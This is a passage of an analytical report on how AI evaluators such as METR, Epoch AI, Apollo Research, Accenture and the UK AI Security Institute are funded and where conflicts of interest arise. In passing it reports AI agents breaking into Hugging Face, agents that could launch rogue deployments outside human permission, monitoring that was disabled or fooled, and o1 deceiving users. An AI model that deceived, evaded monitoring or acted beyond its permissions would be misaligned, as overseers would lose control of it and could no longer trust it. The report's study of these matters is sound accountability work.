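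Accepting credits from several companies only partly protects an evaluator against losing one company's support. AVERI accepts credits from six companies, so losing one would not stop all its work. But an evaluator that lost Anthropic's support could seldom use other companies' credits on Claude. It would have to find money to test Claude, and Anthropic might prefer it not to run those tests. Credits from Amazon and Microsoft are partial exceptions because their cloud services also sell some other companies' models.

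Donors can fill this gap for released models. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $600,000 grant for a "compute budget" from the foundation Coefficient Giving in July 2026, the same amount that the thief who stole from METR used in three weeks. With a grant like this, an evaluator could pay list price for public models instead of relying on free tokens from the developer. Epoch also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

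## Philanthropic funding of nonprofit evaluators

An evaluator that accepts free tokens from developers but refuses their cash needs donors to cover salaries. METR got its first large grant in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. The initiative's members include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. It raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR planned to study how well models act on their own, while RAND concentrated on misuse.

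METR has since raised much more. A post of 14 August 2026, listed in its *Updates*, reported about $71 million in commitments over six months. In its *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November, METR had asked for about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or $15 million in all. Donors may pay their commitments over several years, so the $71 million isn't an annual budget.

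METR names many of its supporters but doesn't say how much each one gave. They include the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. AISI is also a supporter, so METR gets some money from British taxpayers. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

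Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations totalling about $50 million since June 2022, excluding one gift with no stated value. Coefficient gave about $47.8 million of that, or 96%. Coefficient's latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is roughly twice what Epoch AI (2026) reported raising in all of 2025. Epoch also earns fees, some of them from developers, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower than 96%.

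FAR.AI, which tests models and their safeguards, has a wider range of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 and lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds software for studying AI behaviour, set a one-year fundraising target of $11 million. It said in its appeal that it earned about 20% of its funding and planned to spend 60% of donations on expanding its existing research. Only 15%, or about $1.65 million if it met the target, would go towards evaluating new models and urgent public risks. Most of a donation to Transluce therefore pays for tools, which METR, Apollo Research and several developers also use.

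### What donors pay for

Skilled staff are the largest expense that donations can cover and free tokens can't. METR advertises a salary of $286,000 to $503,000 in *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, and on its careers page it describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies. At the midpoint of the advertised range, $1 million pays for about two and a half researchers for a year, fewer than the four implied by the rate in TasteVal. Paying all of METR's roughly 35 employees that much would cost $13.8 million a year, so $71 million would cover about five years. These estimates are rough, because operations staff probably earn less and METR also pays for benefits and offices.

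METR needs to hire people who could also work for developers. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they trained a model, and that evaluators need to understand current research to judge those arguments. High pay may also help with independence, since an evaluator who earns a good salary has less reason to please a possible future employer. But a nonprofit cannot offer shares, and a developer's shares can be worth more than the salary.

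METR's difficulty in hiring may no longer be about money. The earlier appeal said fundraising limited recruitment to some degree. But by August 2026 Barnes was saying METR could raise what it needed, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Business Insider. If that is right, another $10 million would do less for METR than for an evaluator that has candidates but can't pay them.

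Donors also pay for work that has no obvious customer. Transluce says that donations let it put the public interest first when commercial incentives favor something else. Some of this work is for governments. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month project testing models' ability to manipulate people. The results were for the European AI Office, which was about to gain enforcement powers.

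### METR's rules on conflicts of interest

METR's ban on gifts from frontier companies' employees also covers donations that they direct others to make. In its earlier appeal, METR said it was open to gifts from developers' employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current rule excludes some willing donors, but METR no longer has to decide which employees count as senior decision-makers.

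The rule, as METR's *Why donate?* words it, doesn't mention former employees or outside investors, although either may own more of a developer than a typical employee does. It is also unclear whether the rule covers donations through pooled funds. If a developer's employee gives to a fund whose managers then choose METR, the employee arguably hasn't directed the gift. Such gifts could soon involve a lot of money, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

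*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test from METR's policy on conflicts of interest among its own staff. METR writes down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, along with what each person contributed. It then considers whether publishing these details would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports.

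METR's test is sensible in some ways, since it covers friendships and marriages as well as money and distinguishes an engineer who kept the servers running from the person who wrote the conclusions. Its weakness is that METR has to guess what an outsider would think. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets a simpler rule that anyone with a financial interest in a developer stays out of evaluations of that developer. This rule requires less judgement, but it wouldn't cover a close friendship.

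### Donors who own part of a developer

Bak-Coleman objects mainly to how the whole field gets its money and staff. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move among all three. Bak-Coleman examined the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that Transluce set up, and asked how the public would react if oil or tobacco companies had inspectors with similar ties. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* makes a similar argument from inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Members of the movement joined AI companies, became rich, and now give to groups that evaluate those companies.

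METR has at least one financial tie to an investor in a developer it assesses. It receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. Tallinn also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and METR assesses Anthropic. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, both of whom Gyges describes as investors in Anthropic.

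Funding that passes through intermediaries is harder to trace. Gyges says that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. METR's public list of supporters, which isn't complete, includes neither organisation.

A few funders supply most of the money. These are estimates of grants for AI safety of all kinds, including evaluation, from the *AI safety funder bulletin*:

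| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Several large donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
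| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Coefficient's share of the total for these six falls from 75% to 57%, though the figures are partly guesswork and some money may appear in two rows. The fall suggests less reliance on a single donor, but part of it comes from funding by the OpenAI Foundation, which has a much more direct interest in a developer than Coefficient does.

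If a donor gives an evaluator $5 million a year and owns $500 million of a developer's shares, a report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the donor as much as a year's grant. Even if the donor never complained, an evaluator that knew about the shares might soften its wording, or the donor might find other projects more appealing the next year.

METR responds to such concerns by saying that it takes no funding from AI companies. This addresses the serious risk that a developer could cancel a grant after a bad report, but investors can have similar interests even when the company isn't involved. Bak-Coleman expects defenders of this funding to point out that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Doing so prevents the donor from profiting personally, but the charity's future grants then depend on the developer's share price, so an evaluator that relies on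 the charity still gains when the developer does well.

Limiting the size of a donor's stake in AI developers would be more practical than banning donors with any stake. Most large endowments own some Google or Microsoft shares through index funds, so few big donors would qualify under a ban. Evaluators could apply a limit only if donors disclosed their holdings.

Epoch has a more direct version of the problem because it invests some of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It says gains on these shares would give it more money when its work matters most. This hedge is reasonable for a group that forecasts AI progress, but poorly suited to one that also evaluates models.

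Relying on a few donors is risky for an evaluator even if none of them owns shares in AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites tax filings in which Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies ways of controlling untrustworthy AI, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may overstate the loss of support, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant entirely in its first year. But an evaluator with one large backer still has to plan around that backer's decisions.

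### Staff who move between companies, charities and evaluators

The best-known personal connection is through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded what is now Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants. Gyges notes that several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees.

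The Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider evaluators too close to the top companies. One example was METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, but this doesn't establish when he and OpenAI began discussing the seat.

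The field is small, and people from frontier companies are well suited to testing frontier models. This usual defence explains why METR hires them, but not why a report should leave out where they used to work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, because its checklist covers staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who left recently or are discussing a job. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

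Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI and came out in May 2026. METR had mentioned OpenAI when it announced the hire in its progress report, but the AEF-1 checklist for the risk report didn't include his earlier job. METR could have added it in one sentence without losing any expertise.

In a more troubling case from November 2026, one of the people on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures as the source for the talks, so METR did tell readers about the conflict. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't stop a job applicant from going easy on a prospective employer. A shortage of experts is a weak excuse, because job talks are temporary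 and METR could have given the work to a colleague.

### Findings that companies would not choose

Evaluators with these ties still publish results that developers are unlikely to welcome. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It also judged that the agents couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the company's monitoring of its agents. In October 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring.

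SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices, is a similar case. Tallinn is its main funder, yet SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Anthropic still ranks first among the companies it rates.

These results are good evidence that evaluators with conflicts of interest don't simply write what companies want. They are weaker evidence that the conflicts have no effect, because nobody knows how the reports would have read without those conflicts. A developer can also benefit from a moderately critical report, because it makes the developer's openness look sincere.

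Donors' beliefs may matter more than their investments. Many donors fund evaluators because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and a finding that AI agents might escape control supports that view. A report that is unwelcome to Anthropic can therefore please the people who paid for it. Donations could push evaluators towards alarming conclusions while donors' investments push them towards reassuring ones, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. The clearest check would be for an evaluator with different funders to judge the same evidence, but much of what METR sees is confidential, and few other evaluators have comparable access.

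## Evaluation firms paid by developers

METR turns down developers' money, but many other evaluators take it. In these arrangements, the developer chooses the evaluator and pays its fee. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's contracts in unusual detail. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors direct payment, API credits or both, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results.

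### How a developer-pays contract works

The developer chooses the kind of work it wants and the firm to do it, and it can approach a firm it already knows. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for outside groups to test the model on hacking, deception, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks, using their own methods. It also asked biology experts to try their own scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice, then used their answers in its own assessment.

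OpenAI asked for something narrower with gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. It retrained the models to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them, then had outsiders review its methods and results. The reviewers didn't repeat the experiments, which needed equipment that few organisations outside the big developers have. Their review took several weeks and changed how OpenAI did the final retraining. OpenAI also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, which more developers should do. But reviewers hired on these terms mostly judge the experiments the developer thought of running.

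Ownership of the work varies. In OpenAI's contract excerpts, the evaluator (the "Supplier") either keeps the right to use its work for research and publication or, where OpenAI owns the work, gets that right back under a licence. Both arrangements cover only non-commercial use, so a firm would need other terms to sell the same material to another customer.

The evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. The excerpts also treat as confidential the outputs of any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date. Once OpenAI has released a model, an evaluator has a much better case for publishing what it found. If OpenAI shelves the model or uses it only internally, the findings stay confidential unless OpenAI agrees to disclose them. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets, but by then the model will usually be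 obsolete.

Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by that clause can't disclose its fee without permission. This may partly explain why the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored disclosed so little about who paid for them.

The developer decides whether to hire the firm again. OpenAI's rule against paying by result removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but the firm could still lose its next contract over a critical report. Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented evaluator who fears he won't be invited back unless his report is glowing.

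Developers also pay outsiders to build tests, not just to run them on particular models. BigDATAwire (2024) described an Anthropic programme that offered organisations money and access to the company's experts to develop ways of measuring advanced capabilities. The resulting tests can also be run on other developers' models, so the funding has some benefit beyond Anthropic. But Anthropic chooses which proposals to fund, and tests that no developer wants may never be written.

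### Who controls the report

In September 2026 Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over publication. They worried that evaluators working inside their companies would take secrets to rivals. According to The Next Web's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both still wanted strict control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

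Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. Some review makes sense because a new firm might well misread a result, but a right to comment would be enough to deal with honest mistakes. A right to approve reports gives Anthropic more control than that, and it applies to the firms with the least bargaining power.

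OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts. This is hard to reconcile with its 2025 contract excerpts, which require written approval. Either OpenAI has relaxed its practice, or its contracts give it more power than it says it uses.

A developer's comments can also change a report without removing any facts. *OpenAI and Anthropic tried to control publication of independent safety audits* (Walker, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood changed the emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after OpenAI commented on it. They said that, apart from the exclusions they listed, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. METR takes no fee for such work, so a developer can influence a report's wording without paying the evaluator, though a paid firm has one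 more reason to accept the edits.

To prevent leaks, the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This could make paid firms more dependent on each client. A large firm could staff two separate teams, but a firm with six specialists might have to choose a single client, and losing that client would then seriously harm the firm.

### Anthropic and Accenture

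The largest known arrangement of this kind began on 18 September 2026, when Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first of the embedded evaluators it had promised that month. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Its staff will evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), assess whether they behave as Anthropic intends (alignment), and test their safeguards. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators in general to observe models during training, question employees directly and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

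Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) adds the two figures together in its headline. Both are expectations, which are weaker than commitments, and neither is Faculty's fee. Some of the money could go on training staff, building software or testing other companies' models.

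Even so, the sums are very large for this field. One company's half, $1 billion over five years, averages $200 million a year, about 13 times what METR sought for its three main lines of work in 2026. A quarter of that annual sum, spent on researchers at the rate used in TasteVal, would employ about 210 of them, six times METR's whole staff.

According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will fund evaluation directly but says the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Their absence is a fair reason to start with a direct contract, since the alternative was probably to wait. It is a less convincing reason to continue for five years, because a company that expects to spend $1 billion on evaluation could use some of it to set up a pooled fund.

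Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to work with Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amodei called this "our largest ever deployment", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Anthropic also described joint products for banks, hospitals and governments. Accenture now advertises "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" to its clients, along with a cybersecurity platform the two companies launched together.

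If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture's clients might delay projects that Accenture had sold them. Accenture would therefore have a financial reason to prefer a mild report, even without pressure from Anthropic. But Accenture also uses Claude heavily, so it has a reason to want to know about faults, particularly ones that could damage its own systems or expose it to lawsuits. It has much more reason to look for the everyday failures a business customer would notice than for a rare catastrophic risk.

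Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI eight days before the Anthropic deal, according to TechInformed. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year, so losing an evaluation contract would have little effect on it, though the same loss might bankrupt a small specialist. Accenture's independence therefore depends less on the size of the fee than on how much it expects to earn from helping companies adopt Claude, and whether Faculty's evaluators have any stake in those sales. Accenture could reduce the conflict by ensuring that nobody who sells Claude services decides the evaluators' pay or promotion.

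On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter setting out conditions that Accenture does not seem to meet. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) accepts that developers may pay evaluators if payment doesn't depend on the findings. But it asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Several signatories lead or work for evaluators, including Transluce and FAR.AI, that could compete with Accenture for this work. They therefore have an interest in the condition, but it is still sensible.

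### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and handles legal duties for a project. AISI contracted it to develop tests for deception, and it red-teamed an OpenAI service that lets customers retrain models. Apollo found that raising money took more time and effort than expected. By December 2024, it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft, but its leaders still spent a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). They wanted recurring commitments of at least $1 million from donors.

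In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' returns. It argued that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard for a nonprofit to meet. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market. A separate product team would sell safety tools, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. Donors would continue to support its governance work and some of its research.

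The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round. The other investors included Macroscopic Ventures, one of the large AI safety funders listed above. Apollo didn't say how much it raised. To avoid taking assets that donors had paid for without paying for them itself, it hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted and bought it from the nonprofit at that price.

Apollo's main safeguard is to reserve the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and public critic of OpenAI. With one seat in three, or two in six, mission directors can object but can't win a vote alone, and Apollo's announcement doesn't mention a veto. Apollo said it was still working on further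 safeguards.

These measures protect Apollo's mission from its investors more than from its clients. If a developer that Apollo evaluates also bought its monitoring software, Apollo would have a smaller version of Accenture's conflict. The software also gives Apollo the opposite incentive, to find more deception, because evidence that AI agents deceive their users makes the software easier to sell. Apollo bars staff with a financial interest in a developer from working on evaluations of it, but that rule doesn't address either problem.

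### Security firms, red-teamers and data suppliers

Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra, relies on venture capital as well as fees. In September 2025 it announced an $80 million funding round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Those investors will want rapid growth, and Irregular has only a handful of frontier developers to sell to. OpenAI lists Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among the outside reports published after OpenAI reviewed them, but does not disclose a fee for Irregular or any other assessor.

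Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, sells security tools and runs contests in which members of the public try to break models' safeguards. In a 2025 contest run with AISI, participants made about 1.8 million attacks on AI agents for a prize pool of about $170,000, or roughly ten cents an attack. A developer couldn't buy that many attempts from salaried experts at that price. The prizes are public because they attract contestants, but fees for private testing generally aren't. Gray Swan also has an unusually close link to OpenAI, because Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and later chaired its safety committee.

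An evaluator's position can change quickly, as Scale AI's did. Scale mainly supplied training data to developers, but it also ran public leaderboards and private tests. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI and Google then moved to cut back their work with Scale. Developers have reason not to show unreleased models to a firm almost half owned by a competitor, and readers have reason to doubt that firm's rankings. Bak-Coleman observes that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling one.

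### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer-funded test was about undisclosed funding. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The best models of the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark only around then, in a revised version of its paper.

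More details became public in January 2025, after critics raised the matter online. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50.

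None of this showed that OpenAI had cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it differed from the version OpenAI had tested in December, and the two tests used different amounts of computing and different sets of problems. Even without training on a test's problems, a developer that has seen them can also gain an advantage over competitors that haven't, for example by choosing the version of a model that does best on similar problems.

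Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open with its contributors. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access at the start, and it could use the withheld solutions to check whether a model did suspiciously better on the problems that OpenAI could study. When Epoch later added a harder set of problems with OpenAI's money, it disclosed the arrangement. These changes were good and easy to make. A written ban on training and a sentence naming the funder would have prevented most of the trouble.

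### Speed against softened findings

The best argument for developer-pays contracts is that they can put a lot of people to work quickly. A developer can hire a firm in the weeks before a release, when a new grant would probably arrive too late. Fees also grow with demand, while Apollo's leaders had to keep asking donors for money. But more money doesn't immediately create more experts, so if Accenture spends heavily on hiring, some of its recruits will probably come from nonprofits and government institutes that can't match its pay.

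The risk is that a firm softens its findings to keep a client, an incentive familiar from financial auditing and credit ratings. A firm that cared only about profit would gain from softening a report if

*d* × *V* > *q* × *L*

where *V* is the profit it expects from the client's future business, *d* is how much a critical report would reduce its chance of keeping that business, *q* is the chance that somebody exposes the softening, and *L* is what exposure would cost it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the future business is worth $3 million in profit, that a harsh report cuts the chance of keeping it by 20 percentage points, and that exposure would cost $10 million. The firm stands to lose $600,000 by being candid, so softening pays unless the chance of exposure is above 6%.

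Most evaluators aren't this cynical, and many took up the work because they worry about AI. If they soften a finding, they are more likely to do it through small choices, such as stopping a test early or calling a result "limited evidence", than by deciding to mislead. The sum still helps show which contract terms matter. Confidentiality lowers *q*, because outsiders can't rerun a test on an unreleased model or see an early draft. For Accenture, *V* includes its business helping other companies use Claude, which could be worth far more than the evaluation work.

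The pressure also depends on what the evaluator finds. Irregular's report that GPT-6 Astra solved far more hacking challenges than its predecessor was a warning, but it also advertised the model's skill to security customers. A report that a model deceives its users, or that its safeguards fail easily, offers the developer no such benefit. Apollo published findings of deception by OpenAI's o1 in 2024, after OpenAI had reviewed them, so a developer's right of approval doesn't block every unfavorable result. But outsiders can't count the reports that developers blocked or evaluators toned down.

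Developers could weaken the incentive without waiting for a pooled fund. A multi-year contract with a fixed fee that the developer can't cancel because of a critical report would make *d* close to zero until renewal. The open letter similarly calls for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after an unflattering finding. Publishing the fee and the redaction rules would be a very small burden on a developer, and would let readers judge how much the evaluator had to lose.

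## The budget of the UK AI Security Institute

Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute (AISI), so it doesn't have to win contracts from developers or grants from donors. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which means its money comes from the department's budget and depends on ministers' priorities.

### From the Taskforce to £66 million a year

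In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It wanted Britain to have its own capability in the technology as well as to make it safe, so the money was not all for testing. By September the government had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce and given it a clearer focus on safety. In November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and promised to keep annual funding at the 2024/25 level until the end of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

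The £100 million was start-up money with no fixed period, so it can't be compared directly with an annual budget. In a February memorandum to Parliament, DSIT (2026) recorded no research and development (R&D) spending by AISI in 2024/25, saying that the institute began at the start of 2025/26. But AISI had been testing models for more than a year by then, and DSIT had described the 2025/26 money as "continued investment". DSIT most likely counted the earlier spending under another heading.

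The first clear annual figure is for 2025/26, the financial year that began in April 2025. That month, DSIT allocated AISI £66 million, about 0.5% of the department's £13.9 billion R&D budget (DSIT, 2025). By February 2026 it had raised the allocation to £69 million. Both figures are for R&D, and some of AISI's overheads, such as offices and personnel services, may be in other parts of DSIT's budget.

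### Four flat years

The government's spending review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, included £240 million for AISI. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to expand the use of AI in Britain. In October, DSIT (2025) divided AISI's share into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. DSIT explained in a footnote that the funding was for planned activity "to maintain current operations".

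The drop from £66 million to £60 million is a cash cut of 9%, or 13% from the revised £69 million. DSIT published the figures without giving a reason for the cut. The cut could be consistent with maintaining operations if 2025/26 included one-off costs, such as equipment or a large round of grants. Otherwise AISI would have had to do the same work with less money.

Of the nine lines in the table in DSIT's plan, only AISI and Britain's contribution to EU programmes were due to get less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which supports high-risk science, was to rise from £184 million to £400 million, and DSIT said it would look for opportunities to give the agency more.

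Inflation makes a flat budget shrink. After *n* years of inflation at a rate *i*, £60 million buys what £60 million ÷ (1 + *i*)*ⁿ* bought at the start. This is the October 2025 plan in 2025/26 prices, with inflation at the Bank of England's 2% target and at 3%:

| Year | Cash | Value at 2% inflation | Value at 3% inflation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025/26 (original allocation) | £66.0m | £66.0m | £66.0m |
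| 2026/27 | £60.0m | £58.8m | £58.3m |
| 2027/28 | £60.0m | £57.7m | £56.6m |
| 2028/29 | £60.0m | £56.5m | £54.9m |
| 2029/30 | £60.0m | £55.4m | £53.3m |

With 2% inflation, AISI would have 16% less purchasing power in the final year than its original 2025/26 allocation gave it, or 19% less with 3% inflation. The drop could be larger, because pay for AI researchers may well rise faster than general prices.

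### The extra £120 million

The plan for flat funding changed after a year. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, a 50% increase on the £240 million it already had for the four years. The money was part of a Budget package for AI safety and British technology firms worth more than £700 million, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

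The announcement does not specify which years the £120 million covers, and the annual increase depends on this. Spread evenly over the four years of the existing plan, the money would bring AISI's budget to £90 million a year. If it covered only the three years from April 2027, the budget would be £100 million a year. At 2% inflation, £100 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £92 million in 2025/26 prices, a third more than the revised 2025/26 budget. In either case, the extra money should more than reverse the cut if AISI gets all of it by 2030.

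The government plans to hold another spending review in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), and ministers could use it to raise or cut AISI's funding for the later years of its four-year settlement. That settlement is still more secure than many of the grants and contracts that pay for other evaluators.

### What the money buys

In its July annual report, DSIT (2026) said that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers between about £65,000 and £145,000 a year, made up of a civil service salary and a technical allowance. At the top of the scale, the allowance was more than half of the total. These salaries are generous for the civil service but low for the field. METR's advertised range starts at about £213,000, nearly 50% more than the top of AISI's range. This figure uses the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News'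 *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted AISI's £120 million to $161 million.

A rough estimate suggests that technical salaries take up a fairly small part of the budget. A hundred people at the middle of the 2025 range would cost £10.5 million. If pensions and national insurance added a third, the total would be about £14 million, a fifth of £69 million. AISI also employs people in policy, operations and management. A large raise for all its technical staff would not use up the extra £120 million.

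AISI gives some of its money to outside researchers. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 for research on AI security and safety. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on how to make AI systems do what their operators intend. In a March 2026 written answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the project was distributing up to £27 million.

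Not all of the £27 million comes from AISI, because the Alignment Project is a consortium. Its partners at the launch in 2025 included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. AISI therefore tests Anthropic's models while running a research fund that Anthropic supports. This is a much weaker tie than a fee for an evaluation, since the grants go to outside researchers, but AISI should publish what each partner contributes.

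AISI also gives METR an undisclosed amount of money. This could be a grant for METR's general research or payment for particular work, and only the payment would clearly belong in a budget for evaluations.

DSIT's published budgets give AISI a single line and don't separate evaluations from grants. The table of main areas of spending in DSIT's annual report doesn't list AISI. A generous estimate for the two grant programmes is £16 million a year, which assumes that AISI paid all £32 million itself and spent it within two years. Adding £14 million for technical staff brings the total to £30 million. The other £39 million of the 2025/26 budget would have to cover other staff, other grants, contractors, computing and equipment, and DSIT's figures don't show how much went to each.

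Model use is probably not AISI's largest expense. The tokens for its December 2026 cyber test cost thousands of dollars, which is tiny next to £60 million, though hundreds of such tests with repeated runs would add up. AISI can also use Britain's public research computers, which have their own budgets, so its spending understates the public cost of its work, much as METR's spending leaves out free tokens.

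### Models by agreement

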